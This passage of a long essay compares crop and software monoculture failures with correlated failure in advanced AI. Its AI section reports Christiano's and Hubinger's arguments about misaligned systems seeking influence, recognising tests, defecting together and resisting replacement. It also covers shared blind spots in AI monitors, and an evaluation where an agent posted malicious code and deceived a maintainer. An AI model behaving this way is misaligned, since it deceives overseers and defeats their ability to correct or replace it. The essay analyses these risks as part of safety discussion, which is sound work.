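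The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act makes buyers responsible for preparing to replace a supplier. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, and it covers computing services in general. Before buying a service for an important function, a firm must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace, and it must have a plan for leaving. The Act allows firms to use several suppliers but does not require it. A plan for leaving is closer to a reserve than to standing diversity. It costs less than running two models side by side, but it doesn't help the firm on the day its only model fails.

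Running two models means testing every product on both and giving some customers the weaker one. Wider use of open-weight models may limit how many products a single fault reaches, but it may also make that fault slower to remove because nobody can recall the copies.

Two suppliers may also provide less diversity than their separate names suggest, as with the corn hybrids, because rival base models have so much in common. In the example of the two operating systems, total failure happened only once in a century because the flaws were independent. If the second system had the same flaw as the first half the time, total failure would happen once in twenty years.

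## The case that AI failures would outrun replacement

Supporters of fast replacement and supporters of diversity both assume that people can replace a faulty component after it fails. Some AI researchers doubt that this will remain true of advanced AI. They worry about *misaligned* systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. They argue that if most advanced systems were misaligned, people could lose the ability to correct them.

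### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, set out the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his account, companies and governments have already handed much of their work to many AI systems by the time anything goes badly wrong. He doubted the usual picture of a single powerful AI that catches its makers by surprise.

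Training keeps whatever behavior scores well. A system with the intended goal scores well, but so does one that seeks influence, because scoring well helps it gain influence. Putting the best-behaved systems in charge doesn't solve the problem, because seeming well-behaved then becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he found it very plausible that it would by default.

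At first these systems would mostly do useful work. Now and then one would fail flagrantly, as when an automated company runs off with the money. Meanwhile society would come to depend on the systems so much that it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then make a few systems fail. The disruption would put other systems in situations unlike their training, and they would fail too. This combines a common-trigger failure with a spreading one. Christiano thought it would differ from an ordinary disaster mainly in the aftermath, when people probably couldn't get rid of the systems.

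He also described a slower failure with no obvious disaster. AI systems would pursue whatever people can measure, so a police force might use them to reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. People would get richer for a while, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Most people might never agree that the system had failed, so replacement would stall at its first stage, noticing the failure.

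In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) explained why many systems might fail together. If one system misbehaves, others can oppose it or alert people, so it doesn't benefit from misbehaving. But once the systems could succeed by acting together, this restraint would disappear for all of them at about the same time, as it does in a revolt. He called his conclusions speculative and put their likelihood in the tens of percent.

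### Hubinger's reasons to expect a shared fault

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) that advanced systems would probably be aligned or misaligned together. ("Takeoff" is the period in which AI becomes far more capable.)

Most of his reasons are economic. Training an advanced system would cost far more than running it, so its developer would deploy many copies and adapt them to new jobs instead of training a new system for each. Most other organizations would find it cheaper to license that system than to build a rival. A government that distrusted foreign AI might build its own, but failed training runs are so expensive that it would probably copy the method that had already worked. Developers would also use the first system to help build its successors, so the successors would tend to share its alignment or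 misalignment. Seed companies had a similar economic reason for putting one cytoplasm in most US corn.

If Hubinger is right, any replacement will probably have the same fault as the system it replaces. Developers would then have to get the first advanced system right, because they could not count on correcting it after release.

A commenter on the post objected that systems can share their algorithms and still differ in alignment, because companies fine-tune them (train them further) on different data for different tasks. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mainly directs it to a task and leaves its goals unchanged. If misaligned goals arise in the base model, many different products can share them, just as many corn hybrids shared the Texas cytoplasm. But products differ in alignment if the goals arise in fine-tuning, and one can then replace another.

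Hubinger also expected such similar systems to coordinate easily, which is less certain. The commenter pointed out that people are structurally similar too and still fail to cooperate, and that even identical systems can come into conflict if each puts itself first. According to Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), copies of a model will have separate contexts and no shared memory for the foreseeable future, and many do a small subtask without knowing its purpose. But copies can make the same mistake without coordinating, just as plants of one variety can catch the same disease.

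### The warnings of 2026

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that even a US president would be as powerless against them as a private citizen is against the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview the following week, he estimated the risk over the next year at closer to 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but gave the interview as a private citizen. His figures are personal judgments and do not come from a model or data set.

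The 2019 essay was about AI already at work throughout the economy, while the newer warnings are more about how quickly developers are improving it. Christiano had already written in 2019 that if progress were fast enough, the same problems would arise inside one AI laboratory, before wide deployment. In that case, diversity among the companies that use AI would not help much.

Christiano said in Toronto that "our brakes are not good enough", and that developers should stop training bigger models until they could reliably slow down later (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Some industry leaders have moved in this direction. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. Later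 that year, he and staff at most of the major Western laboratories signed a statement, which Jack Clark reproduced in full, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. This request for the means to slow down is less than Christiano wanted.

### Five premises and their precedents

The case against replacement draws on five premises:

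1. The failure stays hidden until it is widespread.
2. It unfolds faster than people can respond.
3. Nobody can undo the damage.
4. Institutions depend on the systems too much to switch them off.
5. The systems may work against their own replacement.

Widespread faults have gone unnoticed before. Most US corn already had the Texas cytoplasm when a new race of fungus exposed its weakness. A fungus can spread unnoticed without planning to, and a software flaw can sit in every copy of a program for years. Breeders can infect a few corn plants to learn how the rest will fare, because a plant is equally susceptible whether or not anyone is testing it. But Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can recognize tests and already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. Researchers have begun testing whether they can detect such faults anyway. People may also hide problems.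 According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei warned that AI leaders will be tempted to play down risks and conceal warning signs.

Christiano expects AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, which makes shared faults more serious. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that the success of layered safeguards depends on how correlated their failures are. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot shared by all three, about 5% get past, or fifty times as many.

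The closest precedent for how fast an AI failure could spread is the Slammer worm, which spread within minutes, while the fungus that ruined Gros Michel bananas took decades. But people recovered from Slammer, so speed alone does not make a failure permanent.

For AI, the speed of progress matters as well as the speed of a failure. Christiano thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. He estimated that laboratories would need at least months, and possibly six to twelve, to fix their security (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Until then, a laboratory that paused for safety would risk a rival stealing its model and racing ahead. Amodei worries that governments' early actions are at least a year out of step with AI. If these estimates are right, the response could take longer than the time available. If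 progress is slower, this premise fails, but Christiano's 2019 argument doesn't depend on it. He wrote then that he would be scared even if people had several years.

The loss of the American chestnut comes closest to irreversible damage, but people could still decide what to grow in its place. The people who ran the corn, banana and software systems also stayed in charge after those systems failed. Christiano argues that an AI failure could end human control itself, which no past monoculture failure did. Support for this premise therefore comes from reasoning about how AI systems learn and how much control people will give them, and there is no record of similar events to check that reasoning against.

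Dependence has better precedents, such as the Indian farmers who would not give up Sonalika wheat. US corn growers had less trouble changing because they already bought new hybrid seed every year. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano argued that once people had delegated most work to AI systems, they would have no other option and would eventually be unable to reverse the change. But in his 2023 talk he thought people would probably be all right if every deep-learning system turned against them at once, so he did not think society had reached that point. He added that it might not take long. Economic use that doubles every year grows from billions of dollars to trillions in about ten years.

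Dependence on AI prevents people from switching it off altogether, but it prevents substitution only if every available substitute has the same fault, which is what Hubinger expected. A hospital may be unable to work without AI for a day and still be able to change models, just as a city that can't do without electricity can replace a broken generator.

The final premise is that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals might try to stop people from correcting or replacing it. Fungi evolve to overcome resistant varieties and attackers rewrite their worms, but the corn and the operating systems themselves did nothing to prevent their replacement.

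### Visible failures and early warnings

Many AI failures are visible and reversible, and a company can often withdraw a faulty model or return to an earlier one. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience relies on corrections of this kind, and Christiano agrees that people can generally correct a single misbehaving system. But anyone who concludes that replacement will keep working is assuming that future failures will resemble the known ones. Hidden failures are harder to find than visible ones, and a failure that ended human control could not already be in the record, so a good record is weak evidence that such a failure won't happen.

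Hubinger thought that if advanced AI systems were all alike, deceptive AI was unlikely to produce a *warning shot*, which is safety researchers' term for an early failure that alerts people to a greater danger. A deceptive system that expected a successor with different goals might act early, even with poor odds, and people would probably catch it. If the successor would share its goals, the system would lose little by waiting, so all the systems could wait until they were likely to succeed. This is a reason to doubt the more hopeful reply that small failures will give warning of large ones.

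The commenter who had questioned Hubinger's premise listed five ways a warning might still come. A crude system might do something that shows how a more capable one would behave. A misaligned system might bungle a deception, or try a long shot because a new system was about to replace it. A researcher might demonstrate the problem, or another AI system might expose it. The commenter thought similarity between systems made only the last less likely. Hubinger thought it also made bungled deceptions and long shots less likely.

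Hubinger and the commenter partly disagreed about what counts as a warning. The commenter included anything that could create agreement among experts, even a fault that developers found in training, such as an AI system learning to pile up points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Hubinger accepted that laboratories would find such faults, but saw a difference between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl as an example.

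Another participant argued that gradual progress would not guarantee a warning. If AI systems became good at deception and at judging their own chances before they were able to take over, they would make no attempt until it was likely to work. The first commenter replied that people deceive one another about much smaller things, and that AI systems would be expected to do the same, for example by tricking a chief executive into handing over a company's money.

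Later events support the commenter on this point. Christiano described an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, earlier in 2026. According to Field, a Claude agent posted malicious code to complete its task and then deceived the software's maintainer. The agent was not trying to take over anything, and people found out what it had done.

Whether such warnings help depends on how people respond. In his 2023 talk, Christiano said that punishing bad behavior in training could teach a system either to stop or to misbehave only when nobody was likely to notice. It is unclear in advance which lesson it will learn. According to the 2019 essay, people who are good at suppressing small failures may never see a medium-sized one. People may also dismiss the failures they do see. Christiano predicted in 2023 that developers would carry on even if a language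 model threatened to kill a user's family. Colorado's bean growers were also slow to act, even after the rust epidemic.

The early-warning reply therefore depends on people tracing small failures to the shared cause and accepting the drawbacks of removing it. In November 2026 Christiano called on laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until their security was better, but admitted that his view was not widely held.

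### Using AI to repair AI

AI can also speed up diagnosis and repair, as it already does in software. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writes that every major AI company plans to use AI to make dangerous AI safe, and asks whether this is as circular as it sounds. It isn't circular if the repairing AI is reliable, and Christiano's own optimistic scenarios have good AI systems keeping bad ones in check. The plan fails if the repairing AI has the same fault as the system it is supposed to repair.

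It also assumes that the steps AI speeds up take most of the time. Suppose that tracing a fault and preparing a substitute take eight days, and persuading everyone to install it takes another eight. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls from 16 days to 8.8, so recovery is less than twice as fast. If AI also makes the failure spread ten times faster, people are worse off than before. To keep up, they would also have to shorten the rollout, for example by agreeing in advance who may withdraw a model and what will replace it.

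### Which premises the conclusion depends on

Recovery is impossible only if nobody can undo the damage and something kept people from preventing it. It is enough that the failure was hidden, that it was too fast, or that people depended on the systems and had no sound substitute. Resistance by the systems matters mostly because it could make the damage permanent. Without that resistance, people could probably rebuild eventually, even after a severe collapse.

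The probability of the conclusion depends heavily on how the premises combine. Suppose, for illustration, that most advanced systems share a serious fault, and that each of the first four premises has an independent 50% chance of being true. If the conclusion required all four, its probability would be about 6%. Since it requires only permanent damage and at least one of the other three, its probability is about 44%. The premises are not really independent, and 50% may be far too high for permanent damage. Even so, refuting one of the other three premises would not defeat the argument, but showing that people could always recover would.

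If only one premise is true, a weaker conclusion follows.

| The only true premise | Closest precedent | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The failure stays hidden | Southern corn leaf blight | Replacement works but starts late, and the substitute must come from a line without the fault |
| It outpaces the response | Slammer worm | Most of the damage comes before any repair, so protection must already be in place |
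| Institutions depend on the systems | Sonalika wheat | Replacement is slow and costly unless users have kept an alternative |
| Nobody can undo the damage | American chestnut | People have time to prevent the failure, but must act on early signs |

Unless the damage is permanent, replacement remains possible even if several of the other premises hold at once. A hidden fault in systems that hospitals, banks and power companies could not switch off might cause years of losses while engineers built a sound alternative. The risk of such losses would be a strong reason to keep a tested reserve, but people could still adopt the alternative once it was ready.

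## US corn, 1970 to 1972: whether a sound substitute was ready

When southern corn leaf blight spread across the United States in 1970, a sound substitute for the faulty Texas cytoplasm already existed. It was normal corn cytoplasm, which US hybrids had carried before seed companies adopted the Texas type. But the companies had enough suitable seed for only part of the crop, and supply did not catch up until the spring of 1972, so much of the 1971 crop still had the faulty cytoplasm.

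### Why seed companies used the Texas cytoplasm

A corn plant has male flowers in the tassel at its top and female flowers on its ears. To make hybrid seed, a company plants two inbred lines in neighboring rows and lets one pollinate the other. To keep the seed-bearing rows from pollinating themselves, companies used to send crews to pull off the tassels by hand. Plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, or T cytoplasm, make no working pollen, so nobody had to detassel them. Other sterile cytoplasms existed, but the Texas type became popular because it did not break down in hot weather, according to Shike in *When the Corn Died*. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* reports that breeders discovered it in the 1940s and put it into more and more of their best lines through the 1960s.

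A plant inherits its cytoplasm only from its seed parent. Breeders could therefore put the same cytoplasm into hybrids that differed in yield, height and ripening time, which depend mostly on genes in the cell nucleus. A sterile line cannot reproduce by itself, so a breeder has to pollinate it with a near-identical line that has normal cytoplasm. Seed companies thus had to keep normal versions of the lines they had made sterile, and these versions later made the recovery possible.

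The weakness was in the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. They sit in the cytoplasm and have some genes of their own. In T cytoplasm they make a protein called URF13, which normal corn lacks. Race T, the new race of the blight fungus, produces a toxin that binds to this protein and makes the mitochondrial membrane leak, so the cell loses its energy supply and dies. A timeline by the American Phytopathological Society dates the discovery that the toxin acts on mitochondria to 1971, after the worst of the epidemic. URF13 is also tied to the male sterility that breeders wanted, so they could not easily remove the weakness and keep that trait.

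### Three warnings

*Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that Race T was first noticed in the Philippines in 1961 and appeared in the Corn Belt in 1969.

Between those dates, a different disease gave growers a warning about T cytoplasm. In the autumn of 1967 a seed producer near Hancock, Wisconsin, found strange symptoms on his corn, and the plant pathologist Gayle Worf traced them to another fungus. Worf describes the outbreak in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). After a cool, wet spring in 1968, this "yellow leaf blight" badly damaged the female rows, which had T cytoplasm, in seed fields but hardly affected the male rows beside them. Worf and a colleague, Deane Arny, then planted inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm. The lines with T cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant.

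That autumn Worf suggested to a meeting of seed producers that they go back to normal cytoplasm for seed meant for vulnerable sites. The chief distributor of inbred seed to the trade answered, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Worf recalled this exchange in writing about fifty years later, so its details may be unreliable, but he and his colleagues published their research in 1970. It showed that the cytoplasm alone could make corn susceptible to a disease, though it did not predict race T.

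Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, noticed southern corn leaf blight in the autumn of 1969. In the spring of 1970 he wrote that the crop's cytoplasm was "essentially uniform" despite the many inbred lines in use, and that most US corn was exposed to a fungus that could cause an epidemic.

Hooker's warning came too late for the 1970 crop. Farmers plant seed that companies harvested the previous autumn, so a change in the seed fields reaches farms a year later. The table shows the first crop that each warning could have protected, assuming that companies had enough normal parent seed and enough workers to detassel the plants.

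| Warning | First seed fields that could change | First farm crop protected |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
| Wisconsin, autumn 1968 | 1969 | 1970 |
| Corn Belt, autumn 1969, and Hooker, spring 1970 | 1970 | 1971 |

Only the first two could have reduced the 1970 losses. The third could have given farmers a nearly full supply of resistant seed in 1971, a year earlier than they got it.

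### From Florida to Ontario in six months

Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* estimates that 85 to 90% of the corn grown in 1970 had T cytoplasm. Race T spread through Florida and other southeastern states from late February to June. By June 18 it covered all of Florida and most of Mississippi, according to a history reposted on Webgrower. Evans (1970) dated the first diagnosis in Kentucky to June. Moist winds then carried huge numbers of spores into the Corn Belt, and by late August the disease had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. It could kill a susceptible plant in 10 to 14 days in favorable weather.

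The government had forecast a harvest of 4.8 billion bushels. The crop fell short by about 700 million, or 15%, and the average yield was 71.7 bushels an acre, against a July forecast of 83.1. Drought caused some of the shortfall. Bauer's figure covers both drought and blight, so the often-quoted loss of 15% from blight alone is probably too high. Shike gives 25%, which is hard to reconcile with the harvest figures. Drought also limited the fungus in the western Corn Belt, which helps to explain why a disease that could attack more than 85% of the crop destroyed much less of it.

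Some local losses were ruinous, though the national average does not show them. Terry Williams, then a research scientist at Pioneer Hi-Bred, told Shike that yields of 10 to 15 bushels an acre were not unusual in badly drained fields and river bottoms. But the country as a whole could absorb the damage. *Blight is right* (2012), on the Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog, quotes a reader who once showed a seminar audience an undated chart of about 70 years of US corn yields and found that nobody could pick out the blight year. The blogger tried it and agreed that 1970 did not stand out much. A poor harvest of this size gave the seed companies time to correct their mistake. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) puts the cost at about $8 billion in today's money.

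### Growing the replacement seed

Finding the cause took up little of the time needed to replace the corn, because Hooker and two Illinois colleagues, Dave Smith and Sung Lim, had started work before the disease became disastrous. Measuring the damage took longer. The blight spread so fast that nobody had accurate figures on its extent until well after the 1970 season (MacDonald, Bauer and colleagues, 1972, *Results of the 1971 Corn Blight Watch Experiment*).

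Obtaining seed took the most time. When the blight reached the Corn Belt, most of that summer's seed fields were already growing T-cytoplasm seed for 1971. Companies did have normal-cytoplasm versions of their sterile lines, along with a few hybrids they had not yet converted to T cytoplasm. One was Pioneer's new hybrid 3369A, which Williams's father planted on 15 acres near Vincennes, Indiana, in 1970. It stood out so clearly from the blighted corn around it that farmers drove from all over to see it.

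To turn this small stock into a national supply, companies had to multiply the normal parent lines, cross them and detassel the female rows. They grew more seed over the winter to gain a generation, and went back to detasseling in 1971, the first full summer of production on normal cytoplasm. That seed went on sale for 1972. The winter crop and the detasseling both added to the cost of seed, and profit margins were already thin.

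Seed companies were still changing over to normal cytoplasm in 1971. Many of the entries in *1971 Virginia Corn Performance Trials* (Genter, Camper and colleagues, 1971) were hand-pollinated samples that companies had made to stand in for normal-cytoplasm seed they had yet to produce commercially. Farmers also received new resistant hybrids that year without the usual long testing. The risk was modest when a hybrid was an old one with its cytoplasm changed back, since farmers already knew how it performed, but greater when the hybrid itself was new. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* notes that the detasseled hybrids did not perform as well as the T-cytoplasm ones had.

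### What farmers planted in 1971

Shike reports that the industry entered 1971 with enough resistant and partly resistant seed for about half a crop. The partly resistant seed included company blends of normal and T-cytoplasm seed. According to Bauer, growers outside the deep South planted 5 to 20% more normal seed than expected. Even if Bauer meant 20 percentage points, and all of that was in addition to Shike's half, about 30% of the crop would still have been fully susceptible. More of the resistant seed went to Illinois, Indiana, eastern Iowa and Missouri, which had suffered most in 1970, while areas that had escaped serious damage planted more susceptible seed.

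Blends may have helped less than the word "resistant" implies. In a trial at Holland, Virginia, Genter and colleagues grew three versions of one hybrid, Clark 777. The normal version yielded 123.5 bushels an acre, while the blend yielded 51.0, barely more than the T version's 49.2. At Warsaw, Virginia, where the blight did less harm, the normal version yielded 11% more than the trial average, the T version 7% less and the blend 19% less. These were small plots of a single hybrid, so they do not prove that blends were useless everywhere. The Holland result does show how much changing the cytoplasm could achieve with nearly everything else about the plant unchanged.

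Some farmers could not get normal hybrids, so they planted old open-pollinated varieties or second-generation seed, which is grain saved from a hybrid crop. Second-generation seed loses much of the hybrid's vigor. Poneleit and Evans (1971), in *Kentucky Hybrid Corn Performance Test-1971*, tested it for four hybrids. At two of their sites, Lowes and Princeton, it yielded between 13 and 46% less than the original hybrids. But few farmers had to plant it. Allen, in *Corn Blight Review*, describes a survey of a seven-state area with more than 60% of the nation's corn, where second-generation and open-pollinated corn together made up only about 1% of the acreage.

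Farmers could not tell a seed's cytoplasm by looking at it, so they depended on what the seller told them. In October 1971 Kentucky began requiring a letter on the front of each seed tag: N for normal cytoplasm, T for male-sterile and B for a mixture. By then companies were reporting good supplies of normal seed for most of the popular older hybrids, and Virginia had enough for all the corn it expected to plant in 1972. Poneleit and Evans expected the fungus to return, so Kentucky growers still had to choose carefully.

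### Help from the weather

Bruns dates the epidemic to 1970–1971, which is closer to what happened in the fields than Balint-Kurti and Pataky's statement that it "lasted just a single year". US corn yields in 1971 were the highest on record, but that does not show that the industry fixed the problem in a year.

The fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier than in 1970. By mid-July 1971, observers had found it in 600 counties, according to NASA's *Corn Blight Watch Experiment Summary Report* (1974). But a warm, dry spring had let farmers plant 10 days to two weeks early, so much of the corn was nearly ripe before the disease could do serious harm. From mid-July to mid-August, the weather was cool and dry. Lesions stayed on the lower leaves, and the cool weather was good for the developing ears. Bauer considered weather the most important reason the blight was mild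 that year and thought warmer, more humid conditions would have made it worse.

NASA and the Department of Agriculture had set up the Corn Blight Watch to track the disease. Every two weeks, observers visited about 1,800 fields while aircraft photographed the region on infrared film. Johannsen and Bauer's *Corn Blight Watch Experiment Results* reports that by the last week of August, about 20% of the acreage had moderate or severe infection and less than 5% had very severe infection. The photographs could distinguish healthy or lightly infected corn from badly infected corn. They did not show the early stages, which begin on lower leaves hidden by the canopy, so they were more useful for measuring damage than for early warning.

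Fields with T cytoplasm still yielded less, averaging 98 bushels an acre in NASA's preliminary figures, against 113 for all the fields sampled. The average of 113 includes the T fields, so the gap between T and normal corn was probably wider, although part of it may come from where farmers planted each kind.

Farther south, normal-cytoplasm seed accounts for more of the improvement. Poneleit and Evans reported that blight severely damaged their T-cytoplasm plants in Kentucky despite nearly ideal growing conditions. They wrote that blight was a smaller problem in the state than in 1970 mainly because most of the seed farmers planted had normal cytoplasm. The Virginia results fit this explanation, since T-cytoplasm Clark 777 lost 60% of its yield at Holland in the same season that much of the Corn Belt escaped the blight.

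By a rough calculation, the replacement seed available in 1971 could plausibly have prevented something like half the damage in a bad year. In 1970, about 87% of the crop was exposed, and the country lost about 15% of the expected harvest. If losses had been proportional to the exposed area, a repeat of the 1970 weather with half the crop exposed would have destroyed about 9%. Having fewer susceptible fields might have slowed the fungus and reduced the loss, while the fungus's early start might have increased it. The rest of the protection came from the weather and from the larger acreage that farmers planted.

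Replacement took about two and a half years, counted from Hooker's first sighting in the autumn of 1969. The fungus had crossed the country in six months.

### What stayed uniform

Replacing Texas cytoplasm with normal cytoplasm still left nearly all US corn with the same type of cytoplasm. Normal cytoplasm was a much safer choice because it had been exposed to US diseases for decades, but it was untested against diseases that had not yet appeared.

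The nuclear genes became somewhat more varied as growers relied less on the six leading inbred lines. Duvick reports that B37, the leading line of 1970, was a parent of the hybrids on 26% of the corn area. Its successor, B73, reached 16% in 1979. But breeders had selected both lines from the same Iowa population, so replacing B37 with B73 added less diversity than switching to an unrelated line would have. Breeders had little direct reason to vary these lines after the blight, since the lines' nuclear genes had not caused the epidemic.

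Companies also returned to male sterility, because detasseling still cost money. Soon after the epidemic, some began to shift toward another sterile cytoplasm, C, which they presumed was resistant, and one plant pathologist warned that this could lead to a second epidemic. In later decades companies used C and a third type, S, neither of which contains URF13, for part of their seed and continued to detassel the rest. The main precaution was to avoid putting any one sterile cytoplasm into most of the crop again. Companies also mixed sterile hybrids with normal seed, but chiefly to supply pollen, and the Virginia trials give little reason to rely on such mixtures against disease.

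The precaution was sensible, because the fungus has other races. *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens* lists races C and S, both found only in China. *Temporal Change, Frequency, and Spatial Distribution of Mating Types of Bipolaris maydis*, a newer study of the fungus, reports that race C was still confined to China. If race C spread to a country that had put C cytoplasm into most of its corn, an epidemic like that of 1970 could follow.

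Not all countries dropped T cytoplasm when the United States did. South Africa kept it in its breeding programs until an outbreak there in 1974, four years after the US epidemic.

### Bad luck or bad judgment

Most accounts treat the epidemic as a mistake by the seed industry. Bruns concludes that seed producers should never again make a crop so genetically uniform, and the National Academy's 1972 report took a similar view of US crops in general. Balint-Kurti and Pataky instead call the epidemic an unusual and unlucky result of an advance meant to make seed production more efficient, and they describe its resolution as an example of timely, careful research by public scientists.

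The companies have a good defense of their original decision, because nobody knew when breeders first put T cytoplasm into hybrids that it made corn susceptible to the blight. An epidemic on this scale also needed a susceptible crop, a new race of the fungus and warm, damp weather at the same time, and the companies controlled only the crop. Bauer thought that the absence of any one of the three would have prevented the epidemic.

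The case is weaker for the late 1960s. By then the industry had the report from the Philippines and Worf's results, and US farmers had already been through a similar epidemic in oats. In the 1940s a related fungus caused Victoria blight in oats to which breeders had recently added a gene for resistance to another disease. As with T cytoplasm, the harm came from a single trait that breeders had spread widely within the previous thirty years. Worf had not asked companies to abandon T cytoplasm. Supplying normal seed just for vulnerable sites would have required some detasseling, but it would have left the companies with more normal parent seed and more experienced crews when they needed both in 1970. They could not control the weather or when race T arrived, but their choice of seed determined how much of the crop was susceptible.

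Pataky does not seem to dispute this. About 40 years after the epidemic, he told Shike in an interview that it had taught the industry that "without diversity, we are vulnerable."

The praise for public research is better supported. State scientists identified the cytoplasm as the cause before the epidemic peaked, and state trials showed farmers which hybrids to buy and what the alternatives would cost them. But the scientists could not make seed grow faster. The companies could have saved that year only by producing more normal seed before they were sure they needed it.

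## Export bananas: whether the trade would accept the substitute

The banana trade took more than half a century to replace Gros Michel, although a resistant substitute was available for most of that time, while US seed companies replaced the Texas cytoplasm in about two and a half years. Reports of Panama disease circulated in Central America from the 1890s, and a scientist recommended a Cavendish banana in 1910, but the largest exporter did not finish switching until 1965. For decades the companies believed they could not sell Cavendish fruit, and they could keep growing Gros Michel as long as they had disease-free land to move to.

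Cavendish is a group of closely related varieties that includes Lacatan, Giant Cavendish, Valery and Grand Nain. Export bananas have no seeds, so growers multiply them from shoots and pieces of underground stem. Each variety is therefore a clone whose plants are nearly identical genetically.

### A trade built around one fruit

Gros Michel had thick skin and compact bunches, so shippers could send whole bunches by sea without packing them. *Consumo de massas, biodiversidade e fitomelhoramento da banana de exportação* (Soluri, 2008) reports that it was practically the only banana sold in North America for seventy years, and that shippers and consumers came to judge every other banana against it. In 1926 United Fruit, the largest of the three US companies that dominated the trade, grew almost nothing but Gros Michel on its 70,000 hectares of working plantations.

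The fungus that causes Panama disease lives in the soil and enters banana plants through the roots. People spread it in planting material and drainage water, and on pack animals. Epidemics struck Costa Rica and Suriname in the 1910s, Honduras and Guatemala in the 1920s, and Jamaica in the 1930s.

Finding the cause accounts for little of the delay. Erwin Smith isolated the fungus in 1910, and E. W. Brandes proved in 1919 that it caused the disease, according to *Panama Disease* (Ploetz, 2005). But quarantines and destroying sick plants mostly failed, and in 1923 a United Fruit scientist reported that twenty years of treatments had not stopped the epidemic.

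### The bananas that buyers turned down

An American scientist working in Cuba recommended Cavendish in 1910, when growers in Asia, Hawaii and the Canary Islands already sold it. That year United Fruit supplied a Cavendish variety called Congo to the Dutch government of Suriname. A modest amount reached the United States before the company told the Dutch that the variety was unmarketable because it spoiled quickly and ripened unevenly.

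Exporters tried again with Lacatan in the 1920s and had similar trouble. The bunches did not ripen the way Gros Michel bunches did, and a fungus rotted the stalks, so fruit dropped onto the floor of the ripening room.

Some growers were keen to switch. In May 1927 dozens of squatters occupied land near La Masica, in Honduras, that the Standard Fruit Company had abandoned because of Panama disease. They sent the president of Honduras a petition with 108 names, asking to grow the resistant Lacatan banana there, and said they would gladly sell the fruit to the company if it could find a market.

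Breeders meanwhile tried to produce a resistant banana that resembled Gros Michel, which was very hard because the plant hardly ever sets seed. At the Imperial College in Trinidad, about 20,000 pollinated flowers yielded fewer than 200 seeds. Seventeen germinated, and five plants survived to bear fruit. United Fruit's own crosses between 1925 and 1928 produced fourteen seedless, edible varieties. The company's J. H. Perman wrote that none of them matched what the public recognized as a banana.

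One of the Trinidad hybrids, I.C.2, did reach the market. Standard Fruit shipped modest amounts of it between 1944 and 1954, but US buyers disliked its small bunches and short fruit. Their rejection was lucky, because I.C.2 later caught Panama disease in Honduras. The second part of Ploetz's *Panama Disease* (2005) attributes the failure to its breeders, who had not tested it against enough strains of the fungus.

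It is hard to judge how much taste hindered acceptance, since most of the evidence comes from companies rather than shoppers. British tasters found well-ripened Lacatan no worse in flavor than Gros Michel, though most preferred the texture of Gros Michel. Uneven ripening, rot and bruising were problems under the trade's handling methods at the time, and US buyers accepted Cavendish once the companies changed those methods. Handling was therefore probably a bigger obstacle than flavor, but I.C.2 shows that size and appearance also mattered.

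### Moving to clean land

In 1926 United Fruit owned 650,000 hectares, more than nine times the area it had planted. When a plantation became infested, the company could abandon it, clear forest or drain wetland elsewhere, and plant Gros Michel again. In 1930 it ended its breeding experiments in Panama and moved its collection of banana plants to Honduras. Soluri writes that the directors had no reason to think the company would run out of land, at least in the near future.

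During the 1930s the company gave up whole divisions on the Atlantic side of Central America and opened new ones on the Pacific side. By 1960 it had abandoned at least 50,000 hectares in the Atlantic lowlands, equal to about 70% of the area it had in production in 1926.

As clean land ran short, the company tried to disinfect the old land by flooding it for three to eight months. By 1953 it had flooded and replanted about 5,700 hectares in Honduras, and by the mid-1950s half of its Honduran fruit came from such land. But the disease returned after about five years.

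Moving made commercial sense for a long time because it spread the cost over many years, while changing varieties meant a large expense at once and a risk of losing customers. When the company left, workers lost their jobs and towns lost their main employer, but the company did not pay for all of these losses. Panama disease was also slow enough that each year's losses looked bearable, whereas the corn blight did so much damage in one summer that seed companies could not put off a decision.

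### One buyer in Britain

Jamaica had little spare land or money. Panama disease, Sigatoka leaf disease and wartime limits on shipping reduced its banana area from 77,000 hectares in the mid-1930s to 24,000 in 1947. Clean soil became so scarce that government breeders struggled to keep healthy plants for their experiments.
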